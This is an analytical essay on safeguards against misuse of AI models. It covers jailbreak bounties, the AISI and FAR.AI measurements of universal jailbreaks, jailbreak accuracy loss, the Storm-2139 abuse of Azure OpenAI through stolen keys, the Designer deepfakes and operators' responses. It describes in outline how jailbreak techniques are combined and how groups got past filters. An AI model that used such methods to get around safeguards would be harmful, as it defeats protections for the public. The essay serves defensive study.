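Training the probe raises a problem that doesn't arise with a phishing classifier, because the probe scores an answer word by word as it arrives instead of scoring a complete page. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph on laboratory safety, but only one goes on to explain how to make a poison. The training labels apply to whole answers, so the paragraph is labelled "harmful" once and "harmless" once. Ordinary training would teach the probe to give it a 50% chance of being harmful.

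Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the points where the probe itself is most suspicious. If z₁, z₂ and so on are its running scores, the error at point t counts with weight

wₜ = e^(zₜ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_T))

With scores of −4, −4 and 2, the weights are about 0.2%, 0.2% and 99.5%. The probe can therefore score the opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as its score rises when the poison appears. The same formula penalizes false alarms, because a single high score in a harmless answer gets nearly all the weight.

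The probe also makes different mistakes from a separate classifier, so combining the two catches more than either does alone. The researchers checked this on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Those attackers had never faced the new system, so the results are weak evidence of how it would do against people who adapt to it. The paper also reports that the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did. The 0.05% average hides this drawback, because chemists and biologists may see far more false alarms than the average user does.

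#### How much better it is

The newest system had about a quarter as many high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt as the old one, but the two had only 14 between them. If they were equally easy to break, the newest would still have had at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time. The three designs that judge the whole exchange had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts combined, against 13 in 695,000 for the old system. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in 20. Judging the whole exchange therefore probably helps, but the table can't show which of the newer designs is hardest to break.

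The comparison isn't exact either, because Anthropic changed the guarded model, half the questions and the way it paid people between campaigns. It also began giving red-teamers practice questions with marking schemes, which should have made the later systems easier to attack.

### Measurements from outside the company

A company that tests its own filter chooses the attackers, the questions and the pass mark. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, by contrast, uses its own experts to attack the products of several companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. On the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The second required a new method and over seven hours of work, about 40 times as much.

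AISI has nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The 40-fold rise also comes from a single pair of systems in one of the best-defended subjects. The same report says progress can look rapid or very slight, depending on the systems and subjects measured. Protection was often much weaker outside biology, and some recent systems were still vulnerable to simple, widely known jailbreaks.

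More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In a public competition on attacking AI agents, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work each company puts into its safeguards.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, is the most recent broad comparison. The researchers collected 67 publicly known or slightly adapted jailbreak techniques and wrote software to combine them. In June and July 2026, they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer on four companies' leading models. The requests covered chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological, explosive and cyber threats.

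Testing ran in three rounds to save money. A combination first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a subject, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75% of the full set of 72. Combinations that passed the last round count as universal jailbreaks for that model and subject.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
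|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000 |

The weaker models had almost no barrier against attackers who already know what tends to work. The expert had not tailored the combinations to any particular model, but they succeeded 77% of the time on Grok 4.5, about 12 times as often as random ones, and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For cyberattacks alone, a random search on Grok 4.5 would cost about $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

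These prices cover only the search, a one-time cost that an attacker can spread over many uses. They also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. The $14,000 for the two strongest models, unlike the $58, is a statistical lower limit calculated from attempts that all failed, and it applies only to someone who searches in the same way.

*Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026), from the security company F5, similarly ranked Claude Fable 5 highest for security in August and Grok 4.5 lowest.

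### What counts as success

These tests all define "universal jailbreak" differently. Anthropic's bounty required ten answers out of ten and its later tests eight out of eight, while FAR.AI accepts 75% of the requests in a subject. With six answers out of eight, or exactly 75%, the high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's newest system might have qualified under FAR.AI's rule, although Anthropic doesn't count it as universal. It would also fit a definition in a footnote by Cunningham and colleagues, which requires a universal jailbreak to work on only a majority of the questions.

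The right threshold depends on the attacker. Sharma and colleagues argue that a beginner needs reliable help with nearly every step of making a weapon, and can't tell when an answer is wrong. A jailbreak that fails on two of eight questions might leave a beginner stuck. A trained chemist who lacks one piece of information needs only one answer, and none of these tests would count a jailbreak that gets only that answer as universal.

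A 2026 case shows that a narrow jailbreak can matter. According to F5 (2026), Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify a small number of known software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted the model in June as a result and lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had dealt with the problem. Two weeks later, FAR.AI tested the newly repaired service and found no universal jailbreak, but its count would not have included a jailbreak as limited as Amazon's.

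The phishing contests did not have this difficulty, because a program could check whether a score was below 0.1 and compare two screenshots. Judging a jailbreak requires reading the answer and deciding whether it really helps, and because there are hundreds of thousands of answers, this is usually done by another language model. Franco (2026) put 7,826 harmful requests to two Anthropic models and had three judge models vote on every apparent success, because pipelines with one judge tend to report too many successes.

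FAR.AI's grader makes the opposite mistake. When its staff checked 600 answers by hand, the grader had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes but had missed 23.6% of the real successes. Suppose those rates apply evenly, and let s be the true share of requests on which a jailbreak works. The grader would then report

0.764 × s + 0.023 × (1 − s)

For the reported success rate to reach 75%, the true rate, s, has to be about 98%. A jailbreak that actually worked on 90% of requests would be reported at 69% and left out.

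In biology the grader missed about a third of the real successes, so if we again assume its errors were spread evenly, even a perfect jailbreak would fall short of passing. The errors were not entirely even, because ten biological jailbreaks did pass against an earlier Grok model. Still, a count of zero in biology is weaker evidence than a count of zero in cyber, where the grader missed only 11%. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercount but argue that this doesn't affect the ranking, which seems right given the gap between 385 and zero.

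### Whether the answer is any use

A phishing page altered to evade a detector is as convincing as the original if it looks identical, so the attacker loses nothing in quality, at least when the detector analyzes only code. If the page fails for some other reason, the attacker soon notices that no passwords are arriving.

A jailbreak can make a model's answer worse, because a model that has to decode a disguised question and reply in disguised language has less capacity left for the subject. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% right. Under two of the disguises that had beaten the older filters, it got 49% and 32%, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Someone who used the second disguise would have received detailed, confident and mostly wrong instructions.

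*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreaks reduced models' accuracy by up to 91% on questions with known answers. The size of the loss had little to do with how often a jailbreak worked, so attackers could not assume that the most reliable method gave the best answers. More capable models did no better. These losses would help defenders if they persisted.

The loss of capability that jailbreaks cause probably doesn't offer reliable protection. Timm and colleagues warn against relying on it, citing a later study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), as evidence that the loss disappears as models improve. AISI says its jailbreaks extract information nearly as accurate as a similar model would give without safeguards. Even in Anthropic's test, the two disguises differed by 17 points, so an attacker who tried several might find one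 that did little harm to the model's capabilities.

None of the large tests checks directly whether an answer is correct. Anthropic's graders compare it with an unguarded model's answer, which may itself be wrong, and FAR.AI's look for specific and relevant content. Both measure whether the filter let forbidden material through, not how much a criminal could do with it. AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate real risk.

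### What a null result proves

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of attacks on Anthropic's newest system. To see how much that shows, suppose that such jailbreaks turn up at a steady average rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

If jailbreaks occur at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours falls to 5% when λT is about 3. With T = 1,736, the later test rules out, at the usual 95% level, rates above about one jailbreak every 580 hours. The 2025 public demonstration produced one in 3,700 hours. The later test alone was therefore too short to show that the new system is harder to break than the old one was during that demonstration.

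Assuming a steady rate also overstates the filter's strength, because an expert can achieve much more in an hour than a beginner. In the phishing contest, one entrant needed 320 queries for a perfect score, while another made 110,222 queries and got three points. A filter's strength depends on the best attacker who tries to evade it, and a bounty may never attract that person.

No participant in Anthropic's bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Without the experts' results, readers of the table might have concluded that the system had withstood 569,000 attempts.

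FAR.AI's scores of zero have a similar limitation. Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to the target's responses, because running such attacks on so many requests would have cost too much. They note that these attacks can work best against the most robust systems. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

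The same 1,500 combinations produced hundreds of jailbreaks for two models and none for the other two, so an attacker using ordinary, public techniques will do much worse against some services than others. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because FAR.AI's tests also found no universal jailbreaks for the two more resistant models' predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But this resistance helps defenders less when all four services are open to the public. Someone whom Claude turns away can try Grok next, much as a phisher caught by one detector can look for victims who use another.

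## Misuse of AI services and how operators respond

Unlike red-teamers, who are paid to tell a company how they got past its filter, real offenders keep quiet, so the public learns about misuse of AI services from lawsuits, journalists and the companies' own reports. These sources leave little doubt that people get forbidden material out of guarded services. They contain much less evidence of how often anyone has to fool a classifier to do it, because offenders can also steal an account, ask for things that look harmless, or use a less guarded model.

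### Stolen keys and Storm-2139

Microsoft sells businesses access to OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI Service. In July 2024 the company discovered that outsiders were abusing the service, according to teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform*. That December it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. In February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

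Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the group, which it calls Storm-2139, as a small market. Creators wrote tools to get around safeguards, providers adapted the tools and sold access, often at several price levels, and users made the images. The group got in using credentials that the AI services' customers had left exposed in public places, including API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the service.

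Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants used stolen keys and custom software to get past the company's safeguards and make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Azure already had several layers of protection. Classifiers check both the prompt and the result for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade each on a four-step scale. By default, the service withholds output until the filter has passed it. It also rewrites image prompts to make them safer, and a separate system looks for customers who repeatedly trigger the classifiers.

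The complaint doesn't show how much of the abuse depended on fooling those classifiers. The group needed stolen keys regardless of the filters, because only customers Microsoft has approved can use the service. A thief also benefits from the customer's good record, since the operator sees an established business instead of a stranger. Three of the seven unnamed users in the complaint don't seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules, so the filter hardly mattered to them. They may have just wanted a paid service for free.

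These are allegations in a civil suit. A judge authorised Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on (Law360, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024), but a judge can do that early in a case without deciding whether the claims are true. Microsoft also revoked the group's access and strengthened its safeguards, according to *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, by its lawyer Masada.

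The seizure caused some panic among members, who speculated about who the unnamed defendants were. A few emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online. One anonymous email to the lawyers described a relay service for stolen keys with more than 3,500 users, though the writer may have had reasons to exaggerate.

Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, which brought the case, uses the same method against people who sell phishing kits. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* gives the results up to mid-2026.

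| Operation | What it sold | What the authorities or Microsoft seized | Arrests or sentences listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake ONNX | Phishing kits | 240 domains | Prison sentences of two to three years in Egypt |
| Storm-2139 | Access to AI services through stolen keys | Domains used to sell access | None |
| RaccoonO365 | Phishing kits | 338 domains | Arrests in Nigeria |
| Tycoon 2FA | Phishing that defeats two-step login | 330 domains | None |

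Microsoft said in 2025 that it was preparing to refer Storm-2139 to police in several countries, and it did not name two American suspects, to avoid disrupting a possible criminal investigation. The lack of listed arrests may therefore only mean that the case is moving slowly.

Seizing domains probably does less damage to a group like Storm-2139 than to a phishing service. Storm-2139's customers wanted what it sold and could follow it to a new address, whereas a phishing page's intended victims don't look for a replacement when it disappears. The customers could also try other AI companies, and teiss reports evidence that the group had targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google.

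### The Designer images

In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traces them to the message board 4chan and a channel on the messaging app Telegram, where people used Microsoft's image generator, Designer, to make such pictures of celebrities. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* reports that 404 Media's journalists had seen the images on Telegram a day before they spread on X.

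Microsoft added protections to Designer within about a week. The company said it had been unable to reproduce the images and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters for explicit content, but that it had strengthened its text filtering as a precaution (quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*). DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes* adds that Microsoft could not confirm that the images came from Designer.

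Microsoft's statement and the journalists' account could both be true. A filter can run normally, pass a request that its developers would have wanted to block, and record nothing unusual. Finding no sign of a bypass is therefore weak evidence that none occurred when the only source of such a sign is the filter that missed the request. Journalists noticed the problem because the pictures were public. They would have had nothing to find if someone had used a chatbot to get written instructions and kept them private.

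Microsoft tightened its filters again in March 2024, after one of its engineers, Shane Jones, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about violent and sexual images from Copilot Designer. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reports that the tool began to reject prompts such as "pro choice" and "pro life" and to warn users that they would lose access after repeated violations. It still produced images of violent car crashes and Disney characters.

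Blocking those phrases is a quick fix, but it also affects campaigners on both sides of the abortion debate who use them. Some phishing classifiers made the same mistake with the word "login", which honest people need and phishers can replace.

### What threat reports can show

AI companies publish reports on the misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including state-backed hacking, propaganda, a network of fake dating apps and systems for watching dissidents. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes one of these cases, in which an Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target US naval forces.

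Some misuse may not require fooling a filter. A dating app built to defraud people needs much the same code as a legitimate one, so a programmer could ask for most of it openly. A filter that checks each exchange separately would not flag these requests until one mentioned the fraud.

Distillation, or training another model on a stronger model's answers, can look even more innocent because each question may be harmless and only the volume of questions reveals it. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, distillers often work on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic treats this as a safety problem because the copied model may lack safeguards.

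Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved Claude Fable or Claude Mythos, the company's most capable models. Offenders used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This is encouraging but weak evidence that Fable's stricter filters and Mythos's restricted access work, because Fable had been on general release for less than three of the nine months the report covers, with an interruption in June, and it passes many suspicious requests to an Opus model. Anthropic could also have missed some misuse of Fable.

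Other offenders do not use AI services with safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report* that modified versions of open-weight image generators, which anyone can download and alter, have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. These offenders will not appear in companies' threat reports, because no company sees their prompts.

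#### Why the reports can't give a frequency

A company can report only the misuse it caught. Suppose that a share p of all misuse on a service depends on fooling the filter, and that the operator catches a share d₁ of those cases and a share d₂ of the rest. Among the cases it catches, the share that involved fooling the filter is

p·d₁ / (p·d₁ + (1 − p)·d₂)

If half of the people who misuse a service fool its filter, and the operator catches 10% of them but 50% of the others, only 17% of the caught cases will involve evasion. If the catch rates are reversed, perhaps because evaders leave a trail of failed attempts, the figure is 83%. Nobody outside the company knows either catch rate, and the company can only estimate them.

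Staff then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Scams and fraud fill about four of the report's more than 140 pages, which is presumably a poor guide to how common they are. OpenAI's and Google's reports on misuse of their own models have the same limitation. The cases show that several routes exist, but not what share of offenders takes each one.

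### Bans and the price of another account

Once an operator discovers misuse, the simplest response is to close the account. This limits how many attempts an attacker gets. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts get past safeguards about half the time. The figure comes from prompt injection, so it is only a rough guide to jailbreaks, but it shows what a ban can do. If every attempt is independent and succeeds with probability q, then

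1 − (1 − q)¹⁰ = 0.5

which makes q about 6.7%. An operator that closes the account after three failures reduces the attacker's chance of success from 50% to about 19%. With four accounts, however, the attacker gets twelve attempts and a 56% chance. The calculation also assumes that the operator notices every failure.

The price of a new account therefore limits how well bans work. Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and made millions of dollars, according to Microsoft. If that means less than ten million, the group earned roughly a cent per account on average. At that price, the attacker in the earlier example would have paid about $3 for the 300 accounts used up while testing a filter. These were ordinary Microsoft accounts. An account with a verified owner and a working payment card would cost much more.

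Blocklisting a phishing site similarly forces the phisher to register another domain, typically for about $12 a year. In both cases the operator can also act against the supplier. A court order in December 2023 let Microsoft seize Storm-1152's websites, and Microsoft then recorded a drop of about 60% in sign-ups. It had judged about the same share of earlier sign-ups to be abusive, so the seizure probably stopped most of the fraud for a time, though the group then tried to rebuild.

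Banning a stolen account also affects its rightful owner. When Microsoft cancels a stolen key, for example, the customer who owns it has to replace it before their software works again.

#### Harm that has already happened

A blocklist protects later visitors to a phishing page, but an AI operator cannot withdraw an answer that a user has already copied.

Blocking a jailbreak after someone has used it can still stop other people from using it. If a jailbreak would have produced 1,000 abusive images and the operator blocks it after the fifth, the block prevents 995 of them. This helps a lot when the harm grows with volume, as with scam messages or fake pictures, but does little if the first answer contains complete instructions for a weapon.

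Images fall in between, because a website can delete copies. But people had viewed the Taylor Swift deepfakes more than 27 million times before X acted, according to OECD's *Microsoft CEO demands AI guardrails after viral Taylor Swift deepfakes* (2024). AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Designer* puts the number above 45 million.

### Learning from a miss

An operator can retrain its filter on attacks that got through. Anthropic says it used what it learned from every case in its 2026 report to strengthen its safeguards, and Microsoft changed its filters after the Designer and Storm-2139 cases. Google similarly retrained its phishing classifier every day.

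Operators can retrain a filter on an attack it missed only if someone notices the miss. Some victims of phishing pages report them, but when a chatbot gives a harmful answer in private, often the only person who sees it is the one who wanted it. The operator may never receive examples of the attacks its filter misses, so the next version is trained on attacks that the current one already catches. Sigma's phishing detector has the same problem with pages it confidently misjudges, though a deceived customer can still complain.

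Bug bounties partly make up for the lack of victims to report misuse, but they are expensive, whereas people report phishing for free. Bounties also reveal attacks that red-teamers can think of, while a reported phishing page is one that a criminal has used. But a bounty can uncover a weakness before it causes harm.

Anthropic has added other kinds of outside testing. Before it released Fable 5.1, it commissioned two organisations to attack the cybersecurity filters and had the security company Gray Swan run automated tests. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It has since given the evaluators METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its models similar to what its employees have.

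#### Reading the records later

A filter has to decide while the user waits, but an operator can examine the records afterwards with a slower model or a human reader. Azure's monitoring tracks how often a customer triggers the classifiers and how serious the content is. This can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in a single exchange, such as hundreds of slightly different attempts to generate the same forbidden picture. Phishing analysts do a similar job when they review doubtful pages. Both kinds of review may come too late to protect the first victim.

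Reviewing people's conversations later also requires storing them. Hospitals, banks and law firms may be unwilling or legally unable to let an AI company store theirs. Microsoft lets some customers apply to change how it monitors them. Anthropic has developed a system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that keeps the records in cloud storage under the customer's control and leaves any human review to the customer by default. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic keeping their data.

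Handing the review to the customer should work quite well when a thief is using the customer's key, because the customer pays for that use and has a strong reason to look for it. A business has much less reason to report its own employees, or to expose itself if it is a front. Against a dishonest customer, the operator depends on having carefully checked the customer's eligibility before granting access.

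### One model with two levels of access

Operators can also use identity checks to decide what a user may ask. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model that the company released in two forms on 9 November 2026. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser filters in those fields.

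A verified identity, like domain age in phishing detection, is hard to fake, and it makes the wording of a prompt less important. A request to test a network for weaknesses looks the same from a security firm and from a criminal, so an operator can tell them apart by knowing who is asking, but not with a better text classifier. Attackers then have a reason to steal verified accounts, as Storm-2139 stole keys to Azure, or to deceive the people who check applications.

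#### What the filters cost honest users

The arrangement began in June with Fable 5. When its filters flag a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of the user getting a refusal. This makes false alarms less annoying, so Anthropic can set a stricter threshold, much as Chrome can show a mild warning for pages it would not block. The company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that the filters sometimes catch harmless requests and that they trigger in under 5% of sessions.

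If filters intervened in 5% of sessions, there would be 50,000 interventions in a million sessions. If 1,000 of the million sessions were malicious and the filters caught them all, 98% of the interventions would still affect honest users.

Anthropic's newer biology filters trigger 85% less often on harmless medical and elementary biology questions than the filters that launched with Fable 5. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Part of that second drop comes from a rule change, as Anthropic now lets Fable look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. Allowing more requests reduces the number of flags even if the classifier is no better at distinguishing defenders from attackers.

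Comparing the two versions of the model also gives a rough measure of how much the remaining filters reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Because they are the same model, Fable's stricter filters seem to have prevented it from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise have done. Some of the gap may be chance, and the tasks are probably not typical of most people's work.

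Security and biology researchers bear most of this burden. The Fable 5.1 filters still redirect questions about life sciences research and development, as well as penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only a set of US organisations could use it, and biologists had to wait for Anthropic to open enrolment. The company had expanded both programmes by November, but university departments and large companies will probably find it easier than independent researchers to prove their good intentions.

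Measures against distillation have a similar side effect. Starting with new accounts, Anthropic removed a feature that distillers had exploited. It expects the change to affect software belonging to a small number of customers once the removal applies to all accounts.

### Holding a model back

A company can also delay a model's release if its filters aren't good enough. In an essay on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

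Some press reports combined the pause on releases with another announcement in the same essay. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. Unlike the pause, this delay doesn't depend on the misuse filters. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay doesn't affect models already on sale and that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it.

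Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how the developer tests them. The pause fits that view, since a filter adequate for one model may be inadequate for a more capable one even if it blocks the same share of attacks. If each successful jailbreak could do ten times as much damage, the filter would have to let through a tenth as many to keep the expected harm constant.

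The statement Johnson quotes doesn't put a number on the required standard, so outsiders can't use it to check when the classifiers have met it. Amodei describes the delays as costly, but investors may have disagreed, since Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Nolan also notes that the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community.

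An AI company can withhold a model while it improves the model's filter, whereas Google can't stop people from publishing web pages while it improves its phishing classifier. Withholding a model achieves less when similar ones are available elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues found in late 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so the company may gain only months before people can download something similar. The delay also affects security teams that could have used the new model to find and repair weaknesses, unless the company gives them early access.
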